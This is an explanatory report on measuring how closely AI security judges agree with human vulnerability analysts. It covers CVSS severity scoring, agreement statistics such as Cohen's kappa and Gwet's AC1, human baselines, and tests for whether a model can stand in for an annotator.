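# How closely AI security judges agree with human analysts, and how to bring them closer

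## What security judges decide, and whose judgement they are measured against

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something its owners never meant to allow, such as read another user's files or run their own code on a server. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities, but a login page that accepts any password is. Until recently, only trained people decided which bugs were vulnerabilities and how much each vulnerability mattered. Language models now do some of this work. In this report, a *security judge* is a model that gives a verdict, score or preference on a security question, and an *analyst* is the trained person whose verdict it is compared with. How meaningful their agreement is depends on the question they answered and who the analyst was.

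### From a finding to a patch

Employees, outside researchers and, increasingly, models searching through source code find flaws in software. Somebody else then triages each report, which means reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is real, estimating how serious it is and checking whether a fix already exists. A confirmed report goes privately to the maintainer, the person responsible for the software project, who writes and releases a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI company's programme for finding flaws in important software, describes the usual timetable. Finders publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to install it.

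Along the way, the flaw often gets public labels. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw in the wolfSSL cryptography library that let an attacker forge website certificates. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of flaw. CWE-416, for instance, is "use after free", where a program keeps using memory it has already released. The US standards agency NIST maintains the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists CVEs. NVD analysts add details such as severity scores and the products affected.

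The first step has become much easier, but every later step still takes human time. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by 14 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of what he sees to people searching code with AI. Human review has not kept up. Anthropic (2026) calls human triage "the rate limiting step" on its public dashboard of disclosed flaws. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' 37,966 candidate findings. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need more time to write patches.

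*AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Contrast Security paid about $315 in usage charges to scan two million lines of code with AI tools, and that triaging the results cost about $128,000. Contrast sells application security tools, so the ratio deserves some caution. But even if the triage figure were ten times too high, review would still cost about forty times as much as the scan, and that expense is the main reason to want a security judge.

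### The kinds of verdict

The most basic question is whether a reported flaw is real, and the answer depends on several others. According to VulnCheck, a maintainer has to settle whether the finding is a vulnerability or just a bug, whether an attacker can reach the affected component, whether someone found the flaw earlier, and whether it falls outside the project's security boundary, meaning the range of attacks the project undertakes to resist. A judge with access to the source code may assess reachability well and still get the boundary wrong, since the maintainers may never have written it down.

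A second verdict is severity, usually given as a score or a word such as "high". Severity alone does not determine what to fix first. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's threat research unit on Microsoft's October 2026 security release, which carried 1,415 advisories. Microsoft rated 85 of the flaws critical, and attackers had exploited one. A team that patched strictly by severity would have had 85 top priorities. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that patching priorities should also reflect evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the affected machines and the effect on the business. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) handles such considerations with a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score.

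Judges also grade text. They may have to decide whether a person or another model has correctly explained why a piece of code is unsafe. This is much easier with a reference answer, such as the official CVE description or the patch that fixed the flaw, because the judge only has to compare the two accounts. Without one, it has to work out for itself what is wrong with the code. Sometimes judges are instead asked which of two answers to a security question is better, and there may be no correct answer beyond what competent readers would choose.

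*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these into one formula, R = P(X, C). X is the item or items being judged, C is the context (instructions, grading criteria, worked examples), P is the model's evaluation and R is the result. The model gives an absolute verdict on one item, compares two, and ranks more than two. The same model can give different verdicts on the same items under different instructions, so any agreement figure applies only to that model with those instructions.

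### How CVSS turns choices into a score

Severity verdicts mostly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST publishes. In version 3.1, a rater chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and a fixed formula turns these choices into a score from 0 to 10. Raters record the choices as a string of abbreviations called the CVSS vector. For instance, `AV:N/AC:L` means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and that the attack is not complex. The last column of the table spells out all eight choices for one of FIRST's examples.

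| Metric | What the rater decides | Possible values | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high | Low |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high | High, such as an administrator's rights |
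| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something first | None, required | None |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm can cross into components under a different security authority | Unchanged, changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker obtains | None, low, high | Low |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | None, low, high | Low |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the system out of service | None, low, high | None |

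Each value stands for a fixed number. The formula multiplies the numbers for the first four metrics by a constant to get an exploitability part, and combines the three kinds of loss in the last three rows into an impact part. If there is any impact, it adds the two parts, caps the result at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. A changed scope raises the result. The example has an exploitability of 1.23 and an impact of 2.51, so its score is 3.8, which is in the low range (0.1 to 3.9). Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical.

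The analyst's judgement goes into the eight choices, and the score is calculated from them. Small differences in those choices can change the score a lot. Suppose a second analyst thinks that an ordinary user account is enough for the attack. Privileges Required drops from high to low, and the score rises to 5.4, which is medium. If the same analyst also thinks that the leaked information is sensitive enough to count as a high loss of confidentiality, the score becomes 7.1, which is high and two bands above the first analyst's score, even though the two agree on the other six metrics.

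Two raters can also arrive at the same score for different reasons, because the metrics allow 2,592 different vectors but at most 101 different scores. Combining labels from different CVSS versions in one dataset can make the labels inconsistent, because version 2.0 had no critical band and called everything from 7.0 upwards high.

### Who the experts are

Studies of security judges compare them with "experts", a word that covers people who know rather different things.

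Researchers often measure AI judges against the NVD's analysts, because their scores are public and plentiful. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NVD analysts added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but did not clear their backlog. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to cover every CVE promptly and began to prioritise selected ones. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE had already supplied one, so a score that a researcher takes from the NVD for a recent CVE may well be the vendor's own. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* notes an exception for scores that NIST thinks do not fit the flaw.

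Paid triage firms examine each item more closely. The six that work with Anthropic reproduce a flaw before rating it, which an analyst working from a written description cannot do. Anthropic acknowledges that these firms can still make mistakes, and the client who pays them could influence their ratings.

Maintainers know the code best, including which parts an outsider can reach. FIRST expects that the organisation maintaining the product, or someone scoring on its behalf, will usually set the base score. But maintainers also have a stake in the rating, because they have to fix the flaws they accept and a critical rating reflects on their own work.

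Researchers also recruit people to label data for a study. Practitioners bring professional experience, though often none with the particular product, and they see only the material the researchers show them. Doctoral students in security may read code just as well, but many have never had to decide what a company should patch this week. Some researchers label the data themselves. They know what result they are hoping for, and they may also have written the judge's instructions, so that the judge applies their own interpretation of the criteria. High agreement is then easier to reach and less informative.

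### Agreeing with a person and being right

In July 2026 a new account on the code-sharing site GitHub published a batch of vulnerability reports, several of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, found that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) soon listed two of the supposed flaws at 9.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds its own assessments to CVE records, agreed that the batch was critical. Red Hat, a large software vendor, first gave one of them the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6.

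Berger and other researchers at the security company JFrog found that the flaws reported in SQLite did not exist. They compiled the official releases and ran the attack code from the reports, and nothing crashed. One report placed the flaw in a function that was absent from the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. Of 55 reports from the same account, 54 were made up, probably by a language model. On the day JFrog published its analysis, Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE, which runs the CVE list, seemed to have rejected the whole batch.

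Suppose a security judge had been tested against those records a few days earlier. It would have been marked correct if it had read the descriptions and answered 9.8, but wrong if it had searched the code for the function, failed to find it and answered that there was no flaw. Better statistics would not have helped, because even a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches expected by chance, compares two sets of labels with each other and does not check either against the software.

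A test could settle whether a flaw exists, because that is mostly a question of fact, such as whether the program crashes or the attacker gets the file. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even when the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the attack lies outside what the project tries to prevent. Everyone would agree that such a bug is real, but whether it is a *vulnerability* depends on the security boundary the project has promised.

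Severity depends much more on policy. According to FIRST, a committee developing the CVSS formula assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted them into low, medium, high and critical. It then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its output matched the committee's groups, accepting deviations of up to half a point. The formula therefore reproduces the committee's considered opinion about which flaws are worse and uses no measurement of actual damage.

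A base score also reflects a reasonable worst case across all the places where the software runs. FIRST recommends that each organisation adjust it for its own circumstances, such as existing protections or the importance of the affected machine, so the same flaw can correctly be rated critical by a hospital and minor by a hobbyist. Published ratings also change over time. When the research group Epoch AI (2026) rechecked its counts of high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large software organisations, the highest monthly count before April 2026 had risen from roughly 440 to roughly 490 because of revisions to the records.

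If an AI judge and an analyst disagree about whether a flaw exists, at least one of them is usually wrong, and running the code can often show which. But if they disagree about how severe it is, both may have applied the standard sensibly, and it is hard to tell how serious the disagreement is without knowing how much two analysts would differ on the same flaw.

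## How agreement between a judge and experts is measured

To measure how much analysts differ, researchers need at least two of them to label the same items, but some studies use only one. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges of chatbot output, asking for example whether an answer promoted a crime or whether an attack had got past the chatbot's safety training. One person supplied all the correct labels. The best judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of bad outputs it caught. A second person might have scored 0.99 or 0.90 against the same labels, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o agreed with the labeler more or less closely than another human would.

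### From rubric to labels

Measuring agreement starts with a rubric, a written description of what each label means. For severity ratings, it might specify the CVSS version and whether to assume the product's default settings. The judge and the experts should get the same rubric and the same material. If the experts can run the code but the judge sees only a description, they may disagree simply because the experts know more.

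The researchers then pilot the rubric on a few items that will not count towards the result. A pilot can catch mistakes like those made by Biskupski and Kleber's judges. Several models answered "somewhat similar" when the instructions allowed only "similar" or "not similar". Biskupski and Kleber also inspected the explanations of two strong judges, and attributed the few inadequate ones to the judge interpreting the task differently from the annotator. After the pilot, the rubric and the judge's prompt should stay fixed, because otherwise the researchers can keep adjusting the prompt until the judge fits the items they are testing it on.

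The items that analysts check must be chosen independently of the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge sorts 1,000 reports and marks 100 as real, and analysts check only those 100. They will learn how often the judge is right when it marks a report as real, but nothing about any real flaws among the 900 it rejected. A random sample of all 1,000 avoids this problem. If one kind of flaw is rare, researchers can deliberately sample more of it, provided they say so and weight the results back to the original proportions.

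At least two experts then label every item without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. An analyst who has just read "critical, 9.8" may rate a flaw 9.1 when they would otherwise have rated it 7.5. Experts who confer while labeling will also agree more often, but their agreement is then a poor measure of how clear the task is.

The researchers calculate the experts' agreement at this point, before anyone discusses the differences. This figure is the *human baseline*. In the next step, adjudication, the experts or one further expert settle the disagreements and produce a single label for each item. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, follows this order. Two annotators worked separately, the researchers recorded how often they agreed, and the annotators then resolved their differences by discussion. Readers cannot reconstruct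 the baseline from the final labels alone, and software research datasets commonly lack the individual ratings. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, had difficulty finding public datasets that still contained them.

Finally, the researchers compare the judge's labels with each expert's and with the adjudicated label. The adjudicated label is probably closer to the truth than any one expert's label. But a single analyst wouldn't always match it, so a judge that agrees with it 85% of the time could be doing better or worse than an analyst would. The judge's agreement with individual experts is easier to interpret because researchers can compare it directly with the human baseline.

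In Ahmed and colleagues' own results, the baseline changes the meaning of the numbers completely. They gave ten annotation tasks to six models and reported agreement for the best three, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On whether a variable's name suits its value, people agreed with each other at 0.52 and with the models at 0.49. On whether a code change had dealt with a warning from an automatic bug finder, the figures were 0.80 and 0.15. A score of 0.49 looks mediocre in isolation, yet on that task the models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. (These were 2024 models, so the scores themselves are out of date.)

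Measuring a judge only on items where all the experts agreed can overstate its agreement with them, because this removes the hard cases. Researchers may choose these items because their labels are the most trustworthy. Suppose two analysts agree on 80 of 100 findings, and the judge matches them on 76 of those 80, or 95%. If it sides with each analyst on half of the 20 disputed findings, its agreement with each of them over all 100 is 86%. Keeping only the 80 agreed findings also removes the human baseline, because the analysts' agreement with each other rises from 80% to 100% by construction.

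Refusals distort results in a similar way, and they are common with security material. If a judge answers 80 of 100 reports and agrees with the analyst on 72, its agreement is 90% of the answered reports but 72% of all reports. Both figures are useful if the number of refusals is reported with them. Biskupski and Kleber dropped three OpenAI models because content filters blocked the test material. They counted refusals by the remaining models as formatting errors and weighted each topic's score by the number of usable answers. If a judge often refused to assess harmful behaviour, that topic therefore counted for less in the judge's average.

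### Exact agreement and chance

Exact agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, and every study should report it. But it depends heavily on how common each label is. Two raters who each call 90% of findings real at random will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the exact agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Calculating pₑ means multiplying the share of items to which the first rater gave a label by the share to which the second rater gave it, then adding the products for all labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Kappa suits two raters and unordered labels, such as "real" and "not real", or CWE types.

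Nobody observes chance agreement directly. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, it follows from an assumption about how raters would assign labels if they had nothing in common. Cohen assumed that each rater would keep their own label frequencies and assign labels at random. The statistician Kilem Gwet instead assumed that raters guess on only some of the items. His AC1 has the same overall formula as kappa but a different chance term, pₑ. With two labels, pₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two raters gave the first label. With K labels, it is the sum of π(1 − π) over all labels, divided by K − 1. Gwet's pₑ shrinks when one label dominates, whereas Cohen's grows.

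### When almost every finding is real

The difference matters most for rare labels. Suppose two raters review 100 findings from a source that produces few false reports. Both call 90 real and both reject 1. Rater A alone calls 4 real, and rater B alone calls 5 real. The table compares this case with one that has the same nine disagreements but an even split between real and false reports.

| | Few false reports | Even split |
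|---|---|---|
| Both say real | 90 | 45 |
| Only A says real | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says real | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 1 | 46 |
| Exact agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.896 | 0.500 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

In the first case, A calls 94 findings real and B calls 95 real, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896. Kappa is 0.014 divided by 0.104, or about 0.13. For AC1, π is 0.945 and chance agreement is 2 × 0.945 × 0.055, or about 0.104, so AC1 is 0.90.

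This is the *prevalence paradox*, in which exact agreement is very high but kappa is very low. When almost all findings are real, two raters would agree 90% of the time by chance alone, and the nine disagreements hold their actual agreement to 91%, barely above that. Kappa also becomes sensitive to single findings. If both raters had accepted the one finding they both rejected, exact agreement would still be 91%, but kappa would drop below zero.

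When AC1 is high and kappa is low, the high AC1 does not prove that the evaluators can tell the categories apart. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that it might always be appropriate to use AC1, but their own example shows this limitation. Three evaluators classified 57 medical trials. On whether a trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities, all three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, but one evaluator had answered "individual" every time. For the type of study design, AC1 was 0.78, even though Zec and colleagues write that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

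The security example has the same weakness. A judge that called every finding real without reading it would agree with rater A 94% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.94, higher than the AC1 between the two raters, but its kappa would be 0. If the judge's job is to throw out false reports, kappa is the more useful warning, because the raters agreed on only one of the ten findings that either of them rejected. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a related argument by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original measure. Publishing the four counts is safest, since readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

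In practice, raters often have a low kappa even when they agree on almost every item. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts checked 200 model answers and agreed 99% of the time on the label for language, but their average kappa was only 0.17.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) shows that kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when almost all items belong to one category. Five language models decided whether each of 6,675 prompts, drawn from eight public collections of malicious-code requests, asked for runnable code or for knowledge. No human experts labelled the prompts, so the results measure only agreement between the models. Because there were five raters, Young and Moody used Fleiss' kappa. It has the same formula as Cohen's, but pₒ is the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item,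 and pₑ is calculated from the label frequencies of all raters pooled together. Kappa was 0.77 over the whole set. In four of the eight collections, however, nearly every prompt asked for code, and kappa was between −0.08 and −0.01 even though average agreement ranged from 85% to 99%.

In RedCode, one of the four collections, all five models answered "code" for 100 of the 160 prompts, and four of the five did so for the other 60. In a four-to-one split, six of the ten pairs of models agree, so average agreement is (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) / 160 = 0.85. "Code" made up 92.5% of all labels, so chance agreement is 0.861 and kappa is −0.08. Young and Moody recommend reporting average agreement for such collections. That is reasonable, but a collection that is almost entirely requests for code cannot show whether the models would recognise a request for knowledge.

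A content filter also kept one model in the study from answering 123 of the prompts, 115 of them from the AdvBench collection. Young and Moody could calculate kappa only for prompts that all five models had labelled, so AdvBench's kappa of 0.91, the highest of any collection, covers only 405 of its 520 prompts.

### Severity bands and harsh judges

Severity labels have an order. Calling a critical flaw "high" is a smaller error than calling it "low", but ordinary kappa treats both as plain disagreements. Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

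κ(w) = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the labels. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so confusing low with critical counts nine times as much as confusing high with critical. Gwet's AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation, the most common kind, compares each score with that rater's own average, so a constant difference between the raters does not affect it. Suppose an analyst rates 30 flaws, ten low, ten medium and ten high, and a judge rates each flaw one band higher. If the bands from low to critical count as 1 to 4, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, yet the two never agree. Ordinary kappa is −0.29, linear weighted kappa is 0.18 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.57. A team that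 relied on the judge because of its correlation would treat every high-severity flaw as critical. A constant offset is easy to correct once measured, so studies should report the average difference between judge and analyst, with its sign, next to any correlation.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes the same problem with doctors who grade images. For numerical scores, it discusses the intraclass correlation, which has a consistency version and an agreement version. Only the agreement version falls when one rater always scores lower than the others. An intraclass correlation is very hard to interpret if the paper reporting it doesn't say which version it used.

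The choice of statistic also affects measured agreement in real data. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated legal issues that a model had extracted from court judgments. On one scale, the same ratings gave a linear weighted kappa of 0.40, a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.48 and a Pearson correlation of 0.63. On another, both annotators gave the top mark every time, so none of the three statistics could be calculated.

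Triage teams rarely have every analyst look at every report. Fleiss' kappa does not fit that situation, because it needs the same number of ratings for each item, and it also ignores the order of the labels. Krippendorff's alpha handles both problems:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings. It can handle unordered, ordered or numerical labels because the researcher defines the distance between two labels to suit them. Ahmed and colleagues chose it for these reasons. Alpha falls when one label is much more common than the others, for the same reason that kappa does.

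Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. The scale also doesn't account for label frequencies, so the two columns of the table above are rated "slight" and "almost perfect" even though they have the same nine disagreements. Geijer and colleagues add that the scale is inappropriate for AC1. How high kappa needs to be also depends on how the judge is used. A kappa of 0.6 may be fine for a judge that decides which reports an analyst reads first, but far too low for one that closes reports without anyone checking.

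### What a small sample can show

A study with 34 items could easily have produced a different figure with another 34. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much the figure could vary. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

For 91 agreements in 100 items, the interval runs from about 84% to 95%. Biskupski and Kleber had only 34 examples of attacks on a chatbot's safeguards. A judge that got 31 of those right would also score 91%, but its interval would run from 77% to 97%, so it could be almost perfect or wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

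Kappa needs even more data when a label is rare. In the example with few false reports, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval from about −0.18 to 0.45, even with 100 findings. Adding another 100 that are almost all real would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few that were rejected.

Such formulas are unreliable for small or lopsided samples, so researchers often use a *bootstrap* instead. A computer draws items at random from the original sample, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size, and then recalculates the statistic. It does this perhaps 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels that two models gave to research papers, resamples within each group of papers so that every new sample keeps the original mix. To compare a judge with the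 human baseline, researchers can calculate the difference between the two agreement figures in each resample. This is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because the same hard items tend to lower both figures.

More items do not make up for too few experts. With 1,000 findings and two analysts, the confidence interval will be narrow, but it only describes how well the judge agrees with those two analysts. A third may apply the rubric quite differently.

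### Could the judge stand in for an analyst?

Nobody has established how high agreement must be to justify using a judge, so even a precise figure does not settle whether to use one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does.

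The test leaves out one analyst at a time and compares how well that analyst and the judge each agree with the remaining analysts. Suppose two analysts rate a flaw "high", a third rates it "critical", and the judge rates it "high". If the test leaves out the third analyst, the judge matches both remaining analysts and the third analyst matches neither, so the judge does better on this item. If it leaves out one of the first two, that analyst and the judge each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

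Over all the items, this gives two shares for each analyst. One is the share on which the judge did at least as well as the analyst, ρ(judge), and the other is the share on which the analyst did at least as well as the judge, ρ(analyst). Ties count towards both. The judge beats the analyst if a statistical test supports

ρ(judge) > ρ(analyst) − ε

and it passes overall if it beats at least half of the analysts, after a correction for running several tests at once.

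The allowance ε is there because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. At 0.2, a judge can do somewhat worse than every expert and still pass. Experts get the largest allowance because their time costs the most, but in security, expert judgements are often those where a mistake does the most damage, which would be a reason for a smaller ε. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, including by the damage a mistake would do. The choice of ε can easily decide whether a judge passes. In their experiments, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3.

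Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators, because two people do not form a group whose shared view the judge could represent. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough at an ε of 0.2, and 100 to 150 at 0.1. If only one expert is available, researchers can recruit less qualified people and test whether they or the judge come closer to the expert's answers. Researchers could abuse this option by recruiting people so weak that almost any judge would do better, so Calderon and colleagues want studies to describe the annotators and report how well they agreed with each other.

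They tried six models on ten datasets, none of them about software security. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But when three experts compared chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time and, without worked examples in its prompt, did not beat any of the experts. Rare labels are a problem for this test too. In a dataset of summaries, annotators gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top marks, although its scores across the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the annotators'. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

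The test also needs each annotator to label many items, which is a problem when each analyst has handled only a few reports. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if the data show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if three analysts reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the swap must lower alpha by less than 0.04.

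Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. The researchers checked the test itself on one image dataset with known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, the test is unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2.

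## How far trained analysts agree with each other on severity

Human analysts often disagree with each other about severity. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score a few common flaws. On several metrics where only two answers were popular, two participants chosen at random would have agreed about half the time.

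### Eight flaws and 196 analysts

The researchers recruited unpaid participants for their survey in the winter of 2020–21 through security mailing lists, Reddit, two technology news outlets and personal contacts. Of the 207 people who finished, they excluded ten who failed attention checks and one who was under 18. The remaining 196 had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and about half rated their own knowledge of version 3.1 as advanced or expert.

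Wunder and colleagues first asked 21 experienced users which metrics cause arguments. They settled on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, partly because these depend less than the others on how a particular system is set up. Then they looked for common flaws on which those metrics might be hard to rate. The results therefore show how far analysts can disagree on common flaws, but probably overstate how much they disagree on a typical one.

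Each participant scored four of eight flaws from short written descriptions. One group scored two cases of cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser, plus a database flaw and a server that reveals which software version it runs. The other group's flaws were memory errors in Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome, a missing check of the server's certificate in banking apps, and a missing protective setting for a router's cookies.

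| Flaw and metric | Participants' answers | Chance that two participants agree | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS, User Interaction | 76% required, 24% none | 64% | 0.25 |
| Chrome, Attack Vector | About 70% network, 30% local | 58% | 0.33 |
| Acrobat, Attack Vector | About 60% local, 40% network | 52% | 0.21 |
| Five flaws, Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 52% | 0.04 to 0.08 |
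| Stored XSS, User Interaction | 58% required, 42% none | 51% | 0.02 |
| Banking apps, Attack Vector | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent | About 45% | 0.75 |

The third column is calculated from the second. For stored XSS, it is 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.51. Finn's coefficient, the measure the researchers used, is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the answers to the variance they would have if participants chose every value equally often. It treats the values as evenly spaced steps, so "network" is one step from "adjacent" and two from "local". This is why the banking apps have the best coefficient in the table despite having the lowest exact agreement.

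Reflected XSS requires the victim to click a specially made link, while stored XSS puts the attacker's code on a page, where it runs for anyone who opens it. It is debatable whether opening a page counts as user interaction, although FIRST counts it in its official examples. No more than 58% of participants gave the same answer to this question, so even a perfect security judge could not match a randomly chosen participant more often than that.

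The participants split on Scope by about the same ratio for every flaw. One wrote about Scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

A split like this does not always change what a company does, because the score can stay in the same severity band. If everyone used the NVD's values for the other metrics, the stored XSS flaw would score between 4.6 and 6.4 depending on the answers to User Interaction and Scope, all medium. The Acrobat flaw would score 7.8 with a local attack vector and 8.8 with a network one, both high. In practice, analysts differ on the other metrics too, and then the bands change.

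### The same people nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% chose values that put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 (57%) stayed in the same band, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

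The repeated cases were again hard ones. Wunder and colleagues picked stored XSS and Acrobat because answers had varied more for them than for reflected XSS and Chrome. The other two were the server that reveals its version and the missing cookie setting, which make an attack easier but are not enough for one on their own. The CVSS documents are unclear about how to rate such weaknesses. In the main survey, one participant admitted choosing a physical attack vector for one of them just to get a low score. Even so, if a judge had failed to match an answer from one of these analysts, the analyst would often not have given that answer again.

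The researchers compared each participant's answers with FIRST's guidance and looked for traits associated with correct answers. Neither years of using CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of the official documents had a measurable effect. Participants did better if they consulted those documents while scoring, or if they answered more of seven questions about the rules correctly. All the traits together explained about 12% of the variation.

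Wunder and colleagues conclude that unclear metrics and scattered guidance matter more than who the analyst is. The pattern of answers fits that conclusion, but the 12% is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because each participant's result rested on only five answers and luck would leave a lot of variation unexplained in any case. An earlier experiment by Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy did rise with experience.

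Agreement was no better on a random sample of flaws. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) had three of the office's cybersecurity specialists score 72 randomly chosen CVEs, with two specialists assigned to each. They completed 69 and produced the same vector for 8, or 12% (the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 21%). This is a strict test because all eight metrics have to match. If disagreements on the metrics were independent, raters who agreed 76% of the time on each metric would produce the same vector about 12% of the time. The office also tried an AI model and found a similar level of inconsistency.

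These specialists do not score CVEs for a living. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and that it double-checks all their scores.

### The NVD and the organisations that assign CVEs

Professional scores are available in much larger numbers, because many flaws are scored twice. The organisation that assigns a CVE, called a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), may publish a CVSS vector, and the NVD may add its own. By mid-2025 there were 458 CNAs, including software vendors, research groups and bug bounty platforms. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) found 44,180 CVEs up to January 2025 with version 3.1 vectors from both a CNA and the NVD.

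Their measure is the number of metrics, from 0 to 8, on which the two vectors differ. For 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), the median was at least 1, so at least half of each of those CNAs' CVEs differed from the NVD's version on one or more metrics. The measure counts every difference equally, whether or not it changes the severity band. But in one of their analyses, the scores also differed for 26,931 of 43,997 CVEs (61%).

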